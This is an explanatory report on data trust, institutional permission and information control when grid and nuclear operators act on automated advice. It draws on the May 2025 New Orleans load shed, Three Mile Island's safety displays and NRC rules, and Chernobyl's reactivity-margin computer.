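# When operators of critical infrastructure may follow automated advice: data trust, authority and control of information

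## What has to be true before an operator acts on automated advice

Operators in control rooms run power grids, nuclear reactors, pipelines, railways and air traffic. An operator is the person on shift who monitors such a system and can change its state, for instance by opening a circuit breaker or closing a valve. The company that employs the operator is called a utility or an owner. Operators seldom see the equipment, so they rely on instruments, and software processes more and more of the instrument data before it reaches a screen. Decision support is software that informs or advises an operator but does not carry out the action.

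The amount of automated advice operators get varies by industry. Engineers facing a congested power line have little and work mostly from experience and simulations they explore by hand, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written by a group with members from two European grid companies and the Swiss Federal Railways. Swiss rail dispatchers already have a system that offers alternative routes. Air traffic controllers are getting more support tools, but they keep the final responsibility for safety.

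An operator can err by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. Better software only partly addresses these errors. The operator also has to trust the data behind the advice, and the operator's institution has to allow the operator to act on it.

### From sensor to breaker

Software might advise an operator to cut off some customers to save an overloaded power line. That advice starts with sensors in substations, which measure current and voltage. Telemetry links carry the readings to the control room. Software called a state estimator combines these imperfect readings into a consistent model of the grid at that moment and flags any that do not fit. Another program then removes each line and generator from the model in turn and calculates what the remaining lines would carry. If one of them would carry too much, software or an engineer works out a remedy and recommends it. The operator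 accepts or rejects the recommendation. If the operator accepts, someone, often in another building, opens the breakers.

The overload usually does not exist yet, but would follow from the next failure. Suppose a line has an emergency rating of 400 megawatts (MW), and the calculation puts its flow at 520 MW, or 130 per cent of the rating, if a larger line nearby were to trip. MISO, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, coordinates the high-voltage grid across much of the central United States. Its procedure *Transmission System Emergency* (2023) requires staff to study whether the failure would spread if the flow would exceed 125 per cent of the rating. They trip the larger line in the model, then keep tripping the most heavily loaded equipment that remains until nothing exceeds 125 per cent. If the simulated collapse cuts off 1,000 MW or more of customers' demand, staff have 30 minutes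 to remove the danger.

Cutting demand ("load") comes after other remedies such as redirecting generators and switching lines. The formula in the procedure is short:

load to cut = relief required ÷ shift factor

The shift factor is the change in flow on the threatened line for each megawatt of load cut at a given place. Reducing the line's flow from 520 MW to 400 MW requires cutting 300 MW of load in a district with a shift factor of 0.4, but 1,200 MW in a district with a factor of 0.1. In some places, cutting load makes the overload worse.

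Something close to this happened around New Orleans on 25 May 2025. A tornado in March had taken out a major line into the area. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to Louisiana's utility regulator, eight generating units were also on forced outage and four on planned outage. At about 4 p.m. MISO's staff concluded that losing one 500-kilovolt line could overload a 230-kilovolt line and start a cascade. They ordered Entergy, the main local utility, to cut 500 MW and its neighbour Cleco to cut 100 MW. About 100,000 customers lost power, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025).

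Operators blacked out a good part of a city although the 500-kilovolt line had not tripped. They were trying to prevent a failure that existed only in a calculation, and the calculation may not have finished. MISO told the regulator that its study had identified the danger, but Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) states that the simulation failed to solve. The outcome is the same either way under MISO's procedure, because staff treat a case as if it had shown a cascade if the study will not solve for legitimate reasons or takes longer than 15 minutes.

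### Trust, reliance and permission

Data trust is an operator's belief that the readings and models behind a display or recommendation match the physical system. Reliance is what the operator does with the advice. In *Trust in automation*, a research review, Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, which they call trust. That attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

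Operators need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See cite examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Institutional permission, as distinct from trust, is the law, licence, procedure or management decision that sets what a tool may do and whether an operator may act on its output. Trust and permission conflicted on 25 May, when MISO's order to cut load reached Entergy's transmission control centre in Jackson, Mississippi, at 4:20 p.m. The centre's models showed no need for cuts if operators first carried out a plan to reconfigure the network and redirect the flow. At 4:25 the operators called MISO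 about the plan and learned that it would not work. The cuts began at 4:33.

Entergy's operators thus acted on a conclusion that their own software contradicted. They had little choice, because the mandatory grid standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require a utility to carry out its coordinator's instruction unless it physically cannot, or unless doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A conflicting model result is not one of these exceptions. The operators therefore had only narrow authority to override, meaning a recognised right to act against an instruction. They also seem to have been unsure whether they could ask questions about one. Entergy now wants its regional reliability body to confirm that operators may query a vague order, although the standard's drafters had already written that nothing in it forbids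 this.

Entergy also lacked authority over some of the load covered by the order. The order applied to "the Slidell and New Orleans areas", but Entergy's distribution staff pointed out that the load in Slidell belonged to Cleco. They could not have carried out that part of the order, however much they trusted the advice. In the invented example, a correct recommendation to cut 300 MW in the district with the best shift factor is useless to an operator whose breakers are all in the next district.

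### Four grades of permission

An institution can let software inform operators, recommend an action to them, act unless they veto it, or act alone. These grades correspond roughly to a scale that human-factors researchers have used for decades. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. For selecting decisions and actions, they set out ten levels of automation, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in full in *Automation in Aviation*.

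| Grade of permission | On the overloaded line | Level on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | The screen shows the predicted overload; the operator works out what to cut | 1: no help with the decision |
| Recommend | Software proposes loads to cut; no breaker opens until the operator approves | 2 to 5: from a full set of options, through a short list and a single suggestion, to execution on approval |
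| Act unless vetoed | Software opens the breakers after a countdown unless the operator stops it | 6: a limited time to veto |
| Act alone | Software opens the breakers | 7 to 10: from always informing the human afterwards to ignoring the human |

Level 1 only loosely matches programs that inform, because it means no help in choosing, yet such a program may have gathered and analysed all the data by itself. On the overloaded line, telemetry and state estimation can run automatically while a person alone chooses what to cut. "Recommend" also covers a wide range of tools. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room, gives operators evidence for and against a range of options. Another tool might offer a single proposal with an "approve" button. Both have a human in the loop, meaning a person who must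 approve an action before it happens.

Gawron also summarises an older five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris, which divides automation at nearly the same points: no automation, suggestion, action with the human's consent, action subject to veto, and full automation.

Unlike these scales, which describe what a machine does, a grade of permission describes what the rules let it do. A utility can buy software that can open breakers by itself but allow it only to make suggestions. Rules can also limit machines that act alone. Protective relays disconnect lines without human involvement, but a NERC standard bars them from tripping below 150 per cent loading so that operators have time to act first.

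Time matters most at level 6. Entergy's operators needed 13 minutes, some of it spent on the phone, to make the first cut after MISO's order. If software had given them two minutes to veto its action, they could hardly have checked anything, and the software would in effect have acted alone.

### Pooled data and restricted data

Entergy and MISO disagreed because Entergy's model included only a simplified version of the neighbouring networks, while MISO's included them in full. This difference matters because power spreads over every available path, so the flow on one utility's line depends on its neighbours' lines and generators. That afternoon, the reconfiguration still solved the problem in Entergy's model but not in MISO's, apparently because of voltage. Entergy has since committed to adding more of Cleco's equipment to its state estimator.

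When many parties pool their data by sending readings to one place, a state estimator has more measurements to compare, so a bad one is more likely to stand out. Pooling also lets the software calculate effects that cross company boundaries.

Under centralised information control, a central authority decides who may record, see or pass on information. This is easy to confuse with having one body hold everyone's data, because that body is also well placed to withhold it. Such control deprives a tool of measurements, and those that remain may still look consistent. An operator who sees no alarms cannot tell whether the neighbour's grid is healthy or the neighbour's data are missing.

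Entergy's report attributes the gap to how its model represented the neighbours and does not mention Cleco refusing to share data. The effect would have been much the same if Cleco, or an authority above both companies, had withheld the data. If the rules had let Entergy's operators in Jackson rely on their own screens, they would have had decent grounds for refusing an order that the fuller model supported. They would have rejected sound advice because they lacked a neighbour's data, without making an obvious mistake.

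MISO's procedure also limits what staff tell market participants and the public about sensitive reliability matters, to protect the grid. This is a mild form of control because the affected utilities still receive the emergency declaration. However, Entergy complains that when MISO declared the emergency at 3:59 p.m., it gave no hint that the reconfiguration plan had failed. MISO's staff may not have known yet, since five minutes later they asked Entergy to study the plan again.

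MISO can call on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand in an emergency. Milton (2025), writing for MISO's independent market monitor in *IMM Quarterly Report*, found that MISO did not call on these customers on 25 May because it had not determined which of them were in places where a reduction would help.

### Wrong readings and unchecked advice

In the example of the 400 MW line, suppose the software is right that the flow would reach 520 MW and that a 300 MW cut is the remedy. The operator checks the advice against a single meter on the line, which has been stuck at a low value since early morning. The advice looks absurd, so the operator rejects it and thinks this is prudent. This is an example of disuse, which means ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped.

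Suppose instead that a faulty meter makes the software predict a flow 60 MW too high. The true figure is 460 MW, or 115 per cent of the rating, which would not have triggered a cascade study. The arithmetic behind the recommendation is still correct, but customers lose 300 MW of supply when a smaller cut, or none, would have been enough.

Advice can also be unsound when every reading is correct. Suppose the software uses a shift factor of 0.4 that an engineer calculated before the tornado, but with the big line down the real factor is 0.2. Cutting 300 MW then brings 60 MW of relief instead of the 120 MW the operator expects. An operator who approves the cut without looking into it shows automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The American Public Power Association describes a case of such a missed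 problem, in which the Southwest Power Pool, another regional coordinator, cut load because of voltage trouble that its forecasting tools had not warned of. The weather had been hotter than forecast.

Before declaring an emergency, MISO's operators must confirm that the real-time values are accurate, that the state estimator and contingency calculation results are reasonable, and that the line ratings are correct. If the operators and the affected utilities cannot agree on conditions at equipment they both monitor, they use the most conservative values. This settles disagreements quickly, but it sometimes means cutting more load than necessary.

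Entergy and MISO accepted the reconfiguration plan on weaker checks. Entergy's engineers proposed it on 22 May based on their own studies, and MISO agreed. MISO confirmed it again at 3:03 a.m. on 25 May, and at 12:56 p.m. its staff said on a call that the plan "relieves the constraint entirely". By 4:25 p.m. they had dropped it. Entergy calls these exchanges informal coordination and will in future ask MISO to test each proposal when it is submitted. An earlier test might not have caught the flaw. Six of the eight forced generator outages began between 21 and 25 May, so a plan that passed on 22 May could have failed on 25 May. Operators did carry out the reconfiguration at 6:18 p.m., after load had been shed, and it helped them restore supply.

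Milton also questions MISO's decision to schedule a generator to run on 25 May for local voltage support. The generator's output added to the flow on the critical line, and Milton thinks cancelling the start would probably have been better.

Checking advice and carrying it out carefully both take time. Entergy's distribution staff normally use a software tool that rotates outages and spares critical customers for as long as possible. The order was too vague for the tool, which did not cover 500 MW of load anyway, so the staff picked circuits by hand and had cut 75 MW by 4:39 p.m. The transmission operators then took over and opened larger breakers. The predicted overload fell below 125 per cent at 4:53, 33 minutes after the order.

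## 1979: Three Mile Island and the first advisory displays for reactor operators

When Entergy's operators doubted an order in 2025, they could phone MISO, which had a fuller model of the grid. On the morning of 28 March 1979, the operators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had little information beyond their own panel. One light on it misled them about where the reactor's cooling water was going, and about half of the core melted.

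### The light and the valve

Unit 2 was a pressurised water reactor, in which water carries heat away from the core under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank called the pressuriser regulates the pressure with a cushion of steam above the water. Operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they used the level in the pressuriser to judge whether the whole system was full.

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Less heat left the reactor, the pressure rose, and within seconds a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened. The reactor shut down automatically and the pressure dropped. The control system then signalled the valve to close, and the light on the panel went out. The operators concluded that the valve was shut, but it had stuck open and coolant kept escaping through it.

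The light tracked the signal rather than the valve's actual position, so it could not show that the relief valve was stuck open. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the plant had installed the light only after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

About two minutes in, emergency pumps started injecting roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The level in the pressuriser rose, although the system was losing water. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit had begun to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser towards the open valve. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. They believed the valve was shut, so they took the rising level to mean there was too much water. Within five minutes of the start, they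 had turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977. The President's Commission found that the Three Mile Island operators had received no specific training on the dangers of coolant reaching its boiling point, even though their utility believed the coolant had reached that point at Davis-Besse. It also concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

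Other instruments did point to a leak. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, but the operators knew of a small leak there and expected heat. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were behind the main panels. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A computer printed the alarms in sequence, but the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. At about 6:20 a.m. the operators finally closed a second valve in the same line, after a supervisor who had just arrived suspected a leak.

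### An overview on one screen

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring a safety parameter display system, a computer display that gives operators an overview of the plant's safety. *Safety parameter display systems*, a retrospective in *Nuclear Safety*, dates the decision to November 1980. The NRC later reviewed the results in *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (NUREG-1342; Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989), which traces the requirement to the layout of the Unit 2 control room. Displays there were far apart and showed the state of single components. Operators struggled to compare readings from the same moment, and some fixated on a few variables while safety functions were at risk.

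The new display had to cover five functions: control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, integrity of the coolant circuit, control of radioactivity, and conditions inside the containment building. To cover containment, a pressurised water reactor's display needed to show the building's pressure, its hydrogen concentration and whether the isolation valves had closed. A good display gave an operator an accurate picture of the plant within ten seconds. The operator still chose what to do, so the display belongs in the "inform" grade of permission.

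The display was advisory partly because the NRC wanted it soon. The agency did not require it to withstand earthquakes or meet the other standards for safety-grade instruments, and utilities could install it without prior approval. Operators therefore still needed the older, qualified instruments. The NRC's staff also worried that operators would rely too heavily on such a convenient display. They required utilities to train operators to handle accidents both with and without it, and wrote that operators should not act on the display alone.

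Some managers took this as a reason to neglect the display. At one plant, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986), several high-ranking managers said that the display was only an aid and that using it was entirely optional, whatever state the plant was in. The operations staff the NRC interviewed there did not know who, if anyone, was supposed to watch it.

### What the reviewers found

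That notice reported on visits to six plants in 1985. Five had orders or licence conditions requiring a working display, and all five had declared their displays operational, but two of the displays were not. Users at one plant said their system had never run for 24 hours without a failure. Some operators said they would not use the display under any circumstances. The NRC said operators were justified in avoiding the faulty systems, so this avoidance does not count as disuse.

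Lapinsky and colleagues then reported on 57 reactor units:

| Requirement | Units that met it, of 57 |
|---|---|
| Designed to run in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | 57 |
| Conveniently placed for its users | 40 |
| Concise | 37 |
| Continuously on display | 21 |
| Procedures and training for work with and without it | 21 |
| Reliable | 12 |
| Sound human-factors design | 12 |

At one plant the screen hung from the control room ceiling, too high for anyone to read. About 30 per cent of the systems often locked up, sometimes because a user who got no response kept typing commands. The staff estimated that about three quarters of US plants still lacked a fully operational display more than five years after the NRC had called for prompt installation.

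The worst problems concerned data trust. Nine systems showed inaccurate or incorrect information that could mislead operators. Most had at least a few faults in two-state signals, such as displaying an open valve as shut. The same error had occurred at Three Mile Island, and these systems were meant to prevent it.

Averaging could also hide a failed sensor. Suppose three sensors measure coolant pressure, and one has stuck at 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi). A display that averages all three without checking them shows:

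displayed pressure = (2 × true pressure + 2,500) ÷ 3

If the pressure reading is 300 psi too high, a low-pressure alarm set at 1,900 psi will not sound until the true pressure falls below 1,600. Better systems first rejected readings outside the instrument's range, then compared the rest with their average, discarded any that were too far from it, and averaged those that remained.

Several programs displayed a loss-of-coolant alarm constantly. They detected leaks by comparing the water entering the coolant circuit with the water leaving it, but their programmers had forgotten to account for the water that normally goes to the pump seals. Later experiments studied how false alarms affect people's willingness to respond. Another system had the opposite fault and could not raise its main safety alarms until the reactor had shut down. Its operators thought it was very reliable because they had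 never seen an alarm during normal running.

On some systems, anyone with a terminal could replace a live reading with a typed value, in a few cases from a corporate office miles away. The screen showed both kinds of value the same way, so operators could not tell when someone else had entered the number they saw.

Most of the twelve reliable systems had gone through thorough software checks and trials in which trained operators used them in simulated emergencies. Operators at these plants generally used the display every day and considered it at least as reliable as any other instrument. This suggests that their trust was calibrated, although the evidence is partly circular because the NRC's reviewers counted operators' opinions when judging whether a system was reliable. The reviewers also considered computer availability and the errors they saw themselves, and never failed a system on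 one measure alone.

### Licensed operators and emergency departures

Under section 50.54(i) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), a utility may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate a reactor's controls, meaning equipment that directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level. Part 55 of the NRC's regulations requires each of these people to hold an individual licence. Section 50.54(i) does not address where the idea for an action came from, so software may suggest one as long as a licensed person carries it out.

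The plant's own licence limits what that person may do through technical specifications, which set operating limits and prescribe many procedures. Until 1983 the regulations never allowed departures from these specifications. The proposed change to the regulations, circulated for the commissioners in *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), gives an example from Three Mile Island. Operators there needed to isolate tanks of pressurised water to keep the nitrogen in them out of the core. The technical specifications prohibited this while the reactor was still at substantial pressure, because nobody had foreseen the situation during licensing.

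Section 50.54(x) now allows a utility to depart from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. Section 50.54(y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had argued for requiring a senior operator because ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications.

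After the accident, a review group had wanted the most senior NRC person available to agree as well. The commissioners declined because, according to Chilk's memo, they thought this would shift the burden of safety from the utility to the regulator, and that NRC staff on site might not be qualified to judge. Instead, the utility must phone the NRC, before acting if time permits. The NRC reviews the decision afterwards, and the commissioners intended to penalise only unreasonable decisions.

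Who counted as senior enough still caused confusion 25 years later. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explained that if someone above the senior operator in the chain of command is available, the decision passes to that person, who needs neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. This is hard to reconcile with Gilinsky's reason for the rule, since a manager without a licence may know less about the technical specifications than the operator whose decision they take over.

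These rules give reactor staff much more authority to override than Entergy's operators had in 2025. But more freedom to depart from the licence would not have prevented the mistake at Three Mile Island, where the operators cut back the cooling because they wrongly believed the valve was shut.

### From displays to computerised procedures

After the accident, plants also rewrote their emergency procedures. The new ones required operators to keep checking the main safety functions throughout an emergency, so they could respond without first identifying exactly what had broken. The simplest computerised procedures only display these instructions on a screen instead of paper. More capable systems use live readings to check whether the condition in a step is true, then recommend the next step. Some can also carry out a sequence of steps once the operator approves and starts it.

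Such a system can follow a procedure correctly and still give bad advice if its inputs differ from those the procedure's writers intended. Lapinsky and colleagues found a case of this in the older displays. Cold water can crack a hot, pressurised reactor vessel, so the procedures told operators to check each coolant loop separately and focus on the coldest. The display's software used the average of all four. If three loops were at 540°F and one was at 300°F, it would have used 480°F. An operator following a computerised step might see only that the condition was satisfied and miss a cold loop that they would have noticed on four separate gauges.

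### What nuclear regulators say about AI advice

So far, the NRC has largely held that its existing rules can be adapted to cover AI. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes an NRC data scientist as saying that an October 2024 review of regulatory gaps found the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". The agency was nevertheless considering more specific requirements. In September 2025 it held a public workshop on the gaps and published an AI strategy, and it planned to develop the regulatory framework further over the following year. Its newer documents may be hard to find under "AI" because an executive order of September 2026 had the agency adopt the term "Super Intelligence" instead, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page.

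The current rule on controls seems to allow an AI tool to recommend a change that a licensed operator then makes, but it does not specify how thoroughly the operator must check the recommendation. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes a project of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, whose participants suggested checking AI output against physics models or fixed rules, or using it only to supplement conventional analysis. This is close to the NRC's old advice not to act on the safety display alone. The participants also suggested basing expectations for AI on what the industry already knows about human decision-making.

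The participants saw a benefit in giving regulators real-time plant data, but warned that this might shift legal responsibility. In 1982, the commissioners had raised much the same objection to having NRC staff approve emergency departures.

Developers are already building tools for operators. Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes an assistant based on a language model that could give engineers and operators real-time information about advanced reactors. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that the company Atomic Canyon worked with industry bodies to develop a virtual assistant for US commercial nuclear plants, and launched it in August 2026.

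Some automation already does more than advise. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the United States. Part 53, a newer set of NRC rules for reactor licensing, also gives automation limited authority to override. Under *Facility licensee requirements*, in the federal government's online code (eCFR), a plant may vary its output to follow electricity demand if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can immediately refuse demands that could threaten safe operation. Any one of the three is enough, so a machine alone can refuse. A person must still approve emergency departures from the licence. At most plants that person is a senior operator, but at plants whose safety does not depend on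 operators' actions, it can be an operator working under a general licence, which covers anyone in such a job who observes its conditions (eCFR, *Generally licensed reactor operators*).

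## 1986: Chernobyl and the safety information its operators lacked

After Three Mile Island, US regulators wanted operators to have a better display. But operators also need the figures on a display to be accurate, and they need to know what those figures mean. Soviet economic planners often lacked accurate figures. The operators at Chernobyl had a computer that calculated a figure important to safety, but it was slow, and nobody had told them why the figure mattered.

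### Planning with false figures

In the Soviet Union, ministries ran factories under a central plan. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes researchers' proposal to link every enterprise in the country through one computer network, which would process economic data in real time and optimise the whole economy. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that self-teaching computers might be managing whole complexes of Soviet industry by 1970.

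Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, had proposed such a network early on. The authorities rejected the proposal in 1959 because the armed forces feared having to share information with civilian planners, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* reports that the authorities also expelled Kitov from the Communist Party and discharged him from the army.

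In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed OGAS, a nationwide system for collecting and processing economic information. It would have had a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 mid-level centres and a local tier below them. The ministries were its main opponents, and in 1970 it failed to get the funding it needed. P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* summarises a 2009 draft paper in which the historian Benjamin Peters partly blames competition and infighting over resources within the state and academia. Peters says that by the 1980s OGAS had split into local factory control systems that could not work together.

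The government introduced automated management systems on a huge scale in the 1970s but left the ministries' power intact. Gerovitch compares the ministries to fiefdoms that did not want to share information or decisions. Each built its own system, incompatible with the others. Lower-level officials distorted their reports to make things look better than they were, and people exchanged accurate information only locally, like black-market goods.

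Suppose a steel mill makes 900 tonnes and reports 1,000. The planning software allocates 1,000 tonnes to pipe factories, and its arithmetic is correct, but 100 tonnes do not exist. A state estimator on a power grid can often catch this kind of error because meters at both ends of a line measure nearly the same flow. A planner could likewise compare the mill's shipments with the factories' receipts, but not if the factories belong to another ministry with an incompatible system. Adding more mills to the calculation does not help if they all exaggerate by a tenth, because the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

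A working OGAS would have made such comparisons easier, but managers would still have had a reason to exaggerate. Gerovitch does not estimate how large the distortions were. The volume of documents was another problem. The number circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, which planners could hardly have used even if every figure had been accurate.

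Responsibility for nuclear power was similarly divided between ministries. The Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery was responsible for reactor design, while the Ministry of Power ran the plants. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for design.

### A margin with two meanings

On 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could power cooling pumps while it slowed down. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing at least 700 MW of heat, out of a maximum of 3,200 MW. During preparations its power fell to about 30 MW, and they could raise it only to about 200 MW. They started the test anyway at 1:23:04 a.m., and 36 seconds later an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. The power surged and destroyed the reactor.

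Much of what is known about the information the operators had comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. In it, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the agency's head, revised its 1986 report on the accident, INSAG-1. An annex contains the 1991 findings of a Soviet state commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg.

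Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type in which graphite sustains the chain reaction and boiling water carries heat away. Its 211 movable rods contained material that absorbs neutrons. Reactivity describes whether the chain reaction is growing (positive), steady (zero) or dying down (negative). The operating reactivity margin is:

margin = reactivity gained if every rod were withdrawn ÷ reactivity controlled by one standard rod

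A margin of 15 means that the rods in the core together hold back as much reactivity as 15 standard rods would. Fifteen fully inserted rods could provide this, as could a larger number of partly inserted ones. The two arrangements respond differently to an emergency shutdown because fully inserted rods cannot reduce reactivity any further. Unit 4's staff apparently believed that any arrangement with a margin of at least 15 was safe, which INSAG called "far from true".

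At full power the margin was supposed to be at least 26 to 30. Below 26 the operators needed the chief engineer's authorisation to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down. An article in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, says that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought these limits were for controlling how power was distributed within the core. The core was 7 metres high and nearly 12 wide, and its distant parts behaved almost like separate reactors, so operators needed some rods in the core to keep those parts in balance.

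The margin also affected how the reactor responded to steam. Water in an RBMK absorbs neutrons, so the chain reaction speeds up when the water turns to steam. This effect grew stronger as operators withdrew rods, until a rise in power produced enough steam to raise the power further.

A small margin could also make the emergency shutdown dangerous. Most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When such a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. The rod took 18 seconds to insert fully, and as it started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose before the absorbing part could take effect.

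The Shteynberg commission cites calculations, made after the accident, of how a shutdown would change reactivity at different margins. The calculations give reactivity in units of β, the delayed neutron fraction. If reactivity rises above β, power can multiply many times within a second.

| Margin, in standard rods | Calculated effect of pressing the shutdown button |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong fall in reactivity |
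| About 15 | Reactivity falls by less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Reactivity rises for the first eight seconds |

### The computer 50 metres away

A plant computer called SKALA, about 50 metres from the control desk, took in data from some 4,000 points and calculated the margin. INSAG says the computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to go through all the measurements and produce the figure. The Soviet commission gives a cycle of five minutes in one place but says elsewhere that, before the accident, the plants recalculated the margin only every 15 minutes. The computer printed the results. No alarm sounded when the margin was too low, and the automatic protection system did not use the margin.

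An operator could also work out the margin by hand, reading the depth of each partly inserted rod, correcting for the uneven scale and adding up the results. This was hardly practical during the test, because at low power the operators had no working detectors inside the core and might need to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

The operators also had reason to doubt the computer. At 7:10 a.m. on 25 April, the day before the accident, it calculated a margin of 13.2, below the shutdown limit. An entry in the senior reactor engineer's log described the program as unreliable because it left out 12 automatic control rods. Counting them would have raised the figure, and Nuclear Engineering International argues that with them the margin was certain to be at least 15. The commission nevertheless treats continued operation as a violation, and believes it was deliberate. It also found that the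 procedures gave operators no instructions for when the calculation was unreliable.

The computer's figure for the margin was back up to 26 by 11:10 p.m. As the power then fell, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, and the operators withdrew rods to compensate. INSAG thinks the operator probably knew that the margin was shrinking but not how small it was. SKALA recorded the reactor's state on magnetic tape at 1:22:30 a.m., but nobody ran the margin calculation. Staff at another plant, in Smolensk, ran it after the accident and got a margin of eight. Even if SKALA had started at once and taken five minutes, the result would have come too late, because the engineer pressed the shutdown button 70 seconds after the recording.

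### Leningrad and Ignalina

The first RBMK, at the Leningrad plant, had an accident on 30 November 1975 that released radioactivity. The official explanation was that a fuel channel had failed because of a manufacturing defect. The Shteynberg commission found this unconvincing and cited the recommendations of an official group set up in 1976 after the accident. The group's members understood that the reactor's design was at fault, and they pointed to the extra reactivity from steam and the need for a faster shutdown. In 1991 their recommendations had still not been carried out.

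The Leningrad operators had let their margin fall well below 15, and limits on the margin were added to the rules after the accident there. Operators at other plants thus received the limits without the reason for them, and those in charge of running RBMK plants did not learn the accident's real causes. INSAG also found that Chernobyl's staff did not know what had happened at Leningrad, and blamed poor communication between the organisations running the plants.

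The problem with the rods came up in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to the Soviet commission, it also appeared in the start-up tests of Chernobyl's Unit 4. In December the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the RBMK design, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity, and that a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

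In 1984 the chief designer wrote to all RBMK plants that it intended to allow no more than 150 rods to be fully withdrawn, with the others at least half a metre into the core. The restriction never entered the operating rules, and INSAG says the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The proposed restriction might not have been enough, because the commission calculated that it would have permitted a margin of three to five, far below the existing limit of 15. The designers therefore knew about the effect but seem not to have worked out how dangerous it was. Their letter had reached the plants, but nobody changed the operators' procedures or explained the danger to them.

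### What better software could have done

Suppose a screen in Unit 4 had shown the margin continuously and recommended a shutdown whenever it fell below 15. This advice would have been good early on, when the rods could still reduce reactivity, but disastrous later. The commission thought that an emergency shutdown from about 12:30 a.m. on 26 April would probably have damaged the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. If the screen had first recommended a shutdown at 12:45, an operator who trusted it and followed the rules might have destroyed the reactor 38 minutes earlier than the actual accident did.

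A display could have predicted the build-up of xenon and warned operators before they withdrew too many rods, and this earlier warning would have had a better chance of working. But they might have taken it to mean only that the power distribution would be harder to control, and thought they could manage that for a short test. The episode on the morning of 25 April also suggests they might have doubted the number.

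More sophisticated software would have needed a model of the reactor, and the official one was wrong. The designers' calculations predicted that if the core lost its water, reactivity would first rise by about 2β and then turn negative, shutting the reactor down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave a rise of about 5β and a runaway reaction. The designers had also not calculated how steam affected reactivity below half power, and the test took place at about 6 per cent of full power. Software built on their model could have falsely reassured the operators, even if it ran quickly and presented its results clearly.

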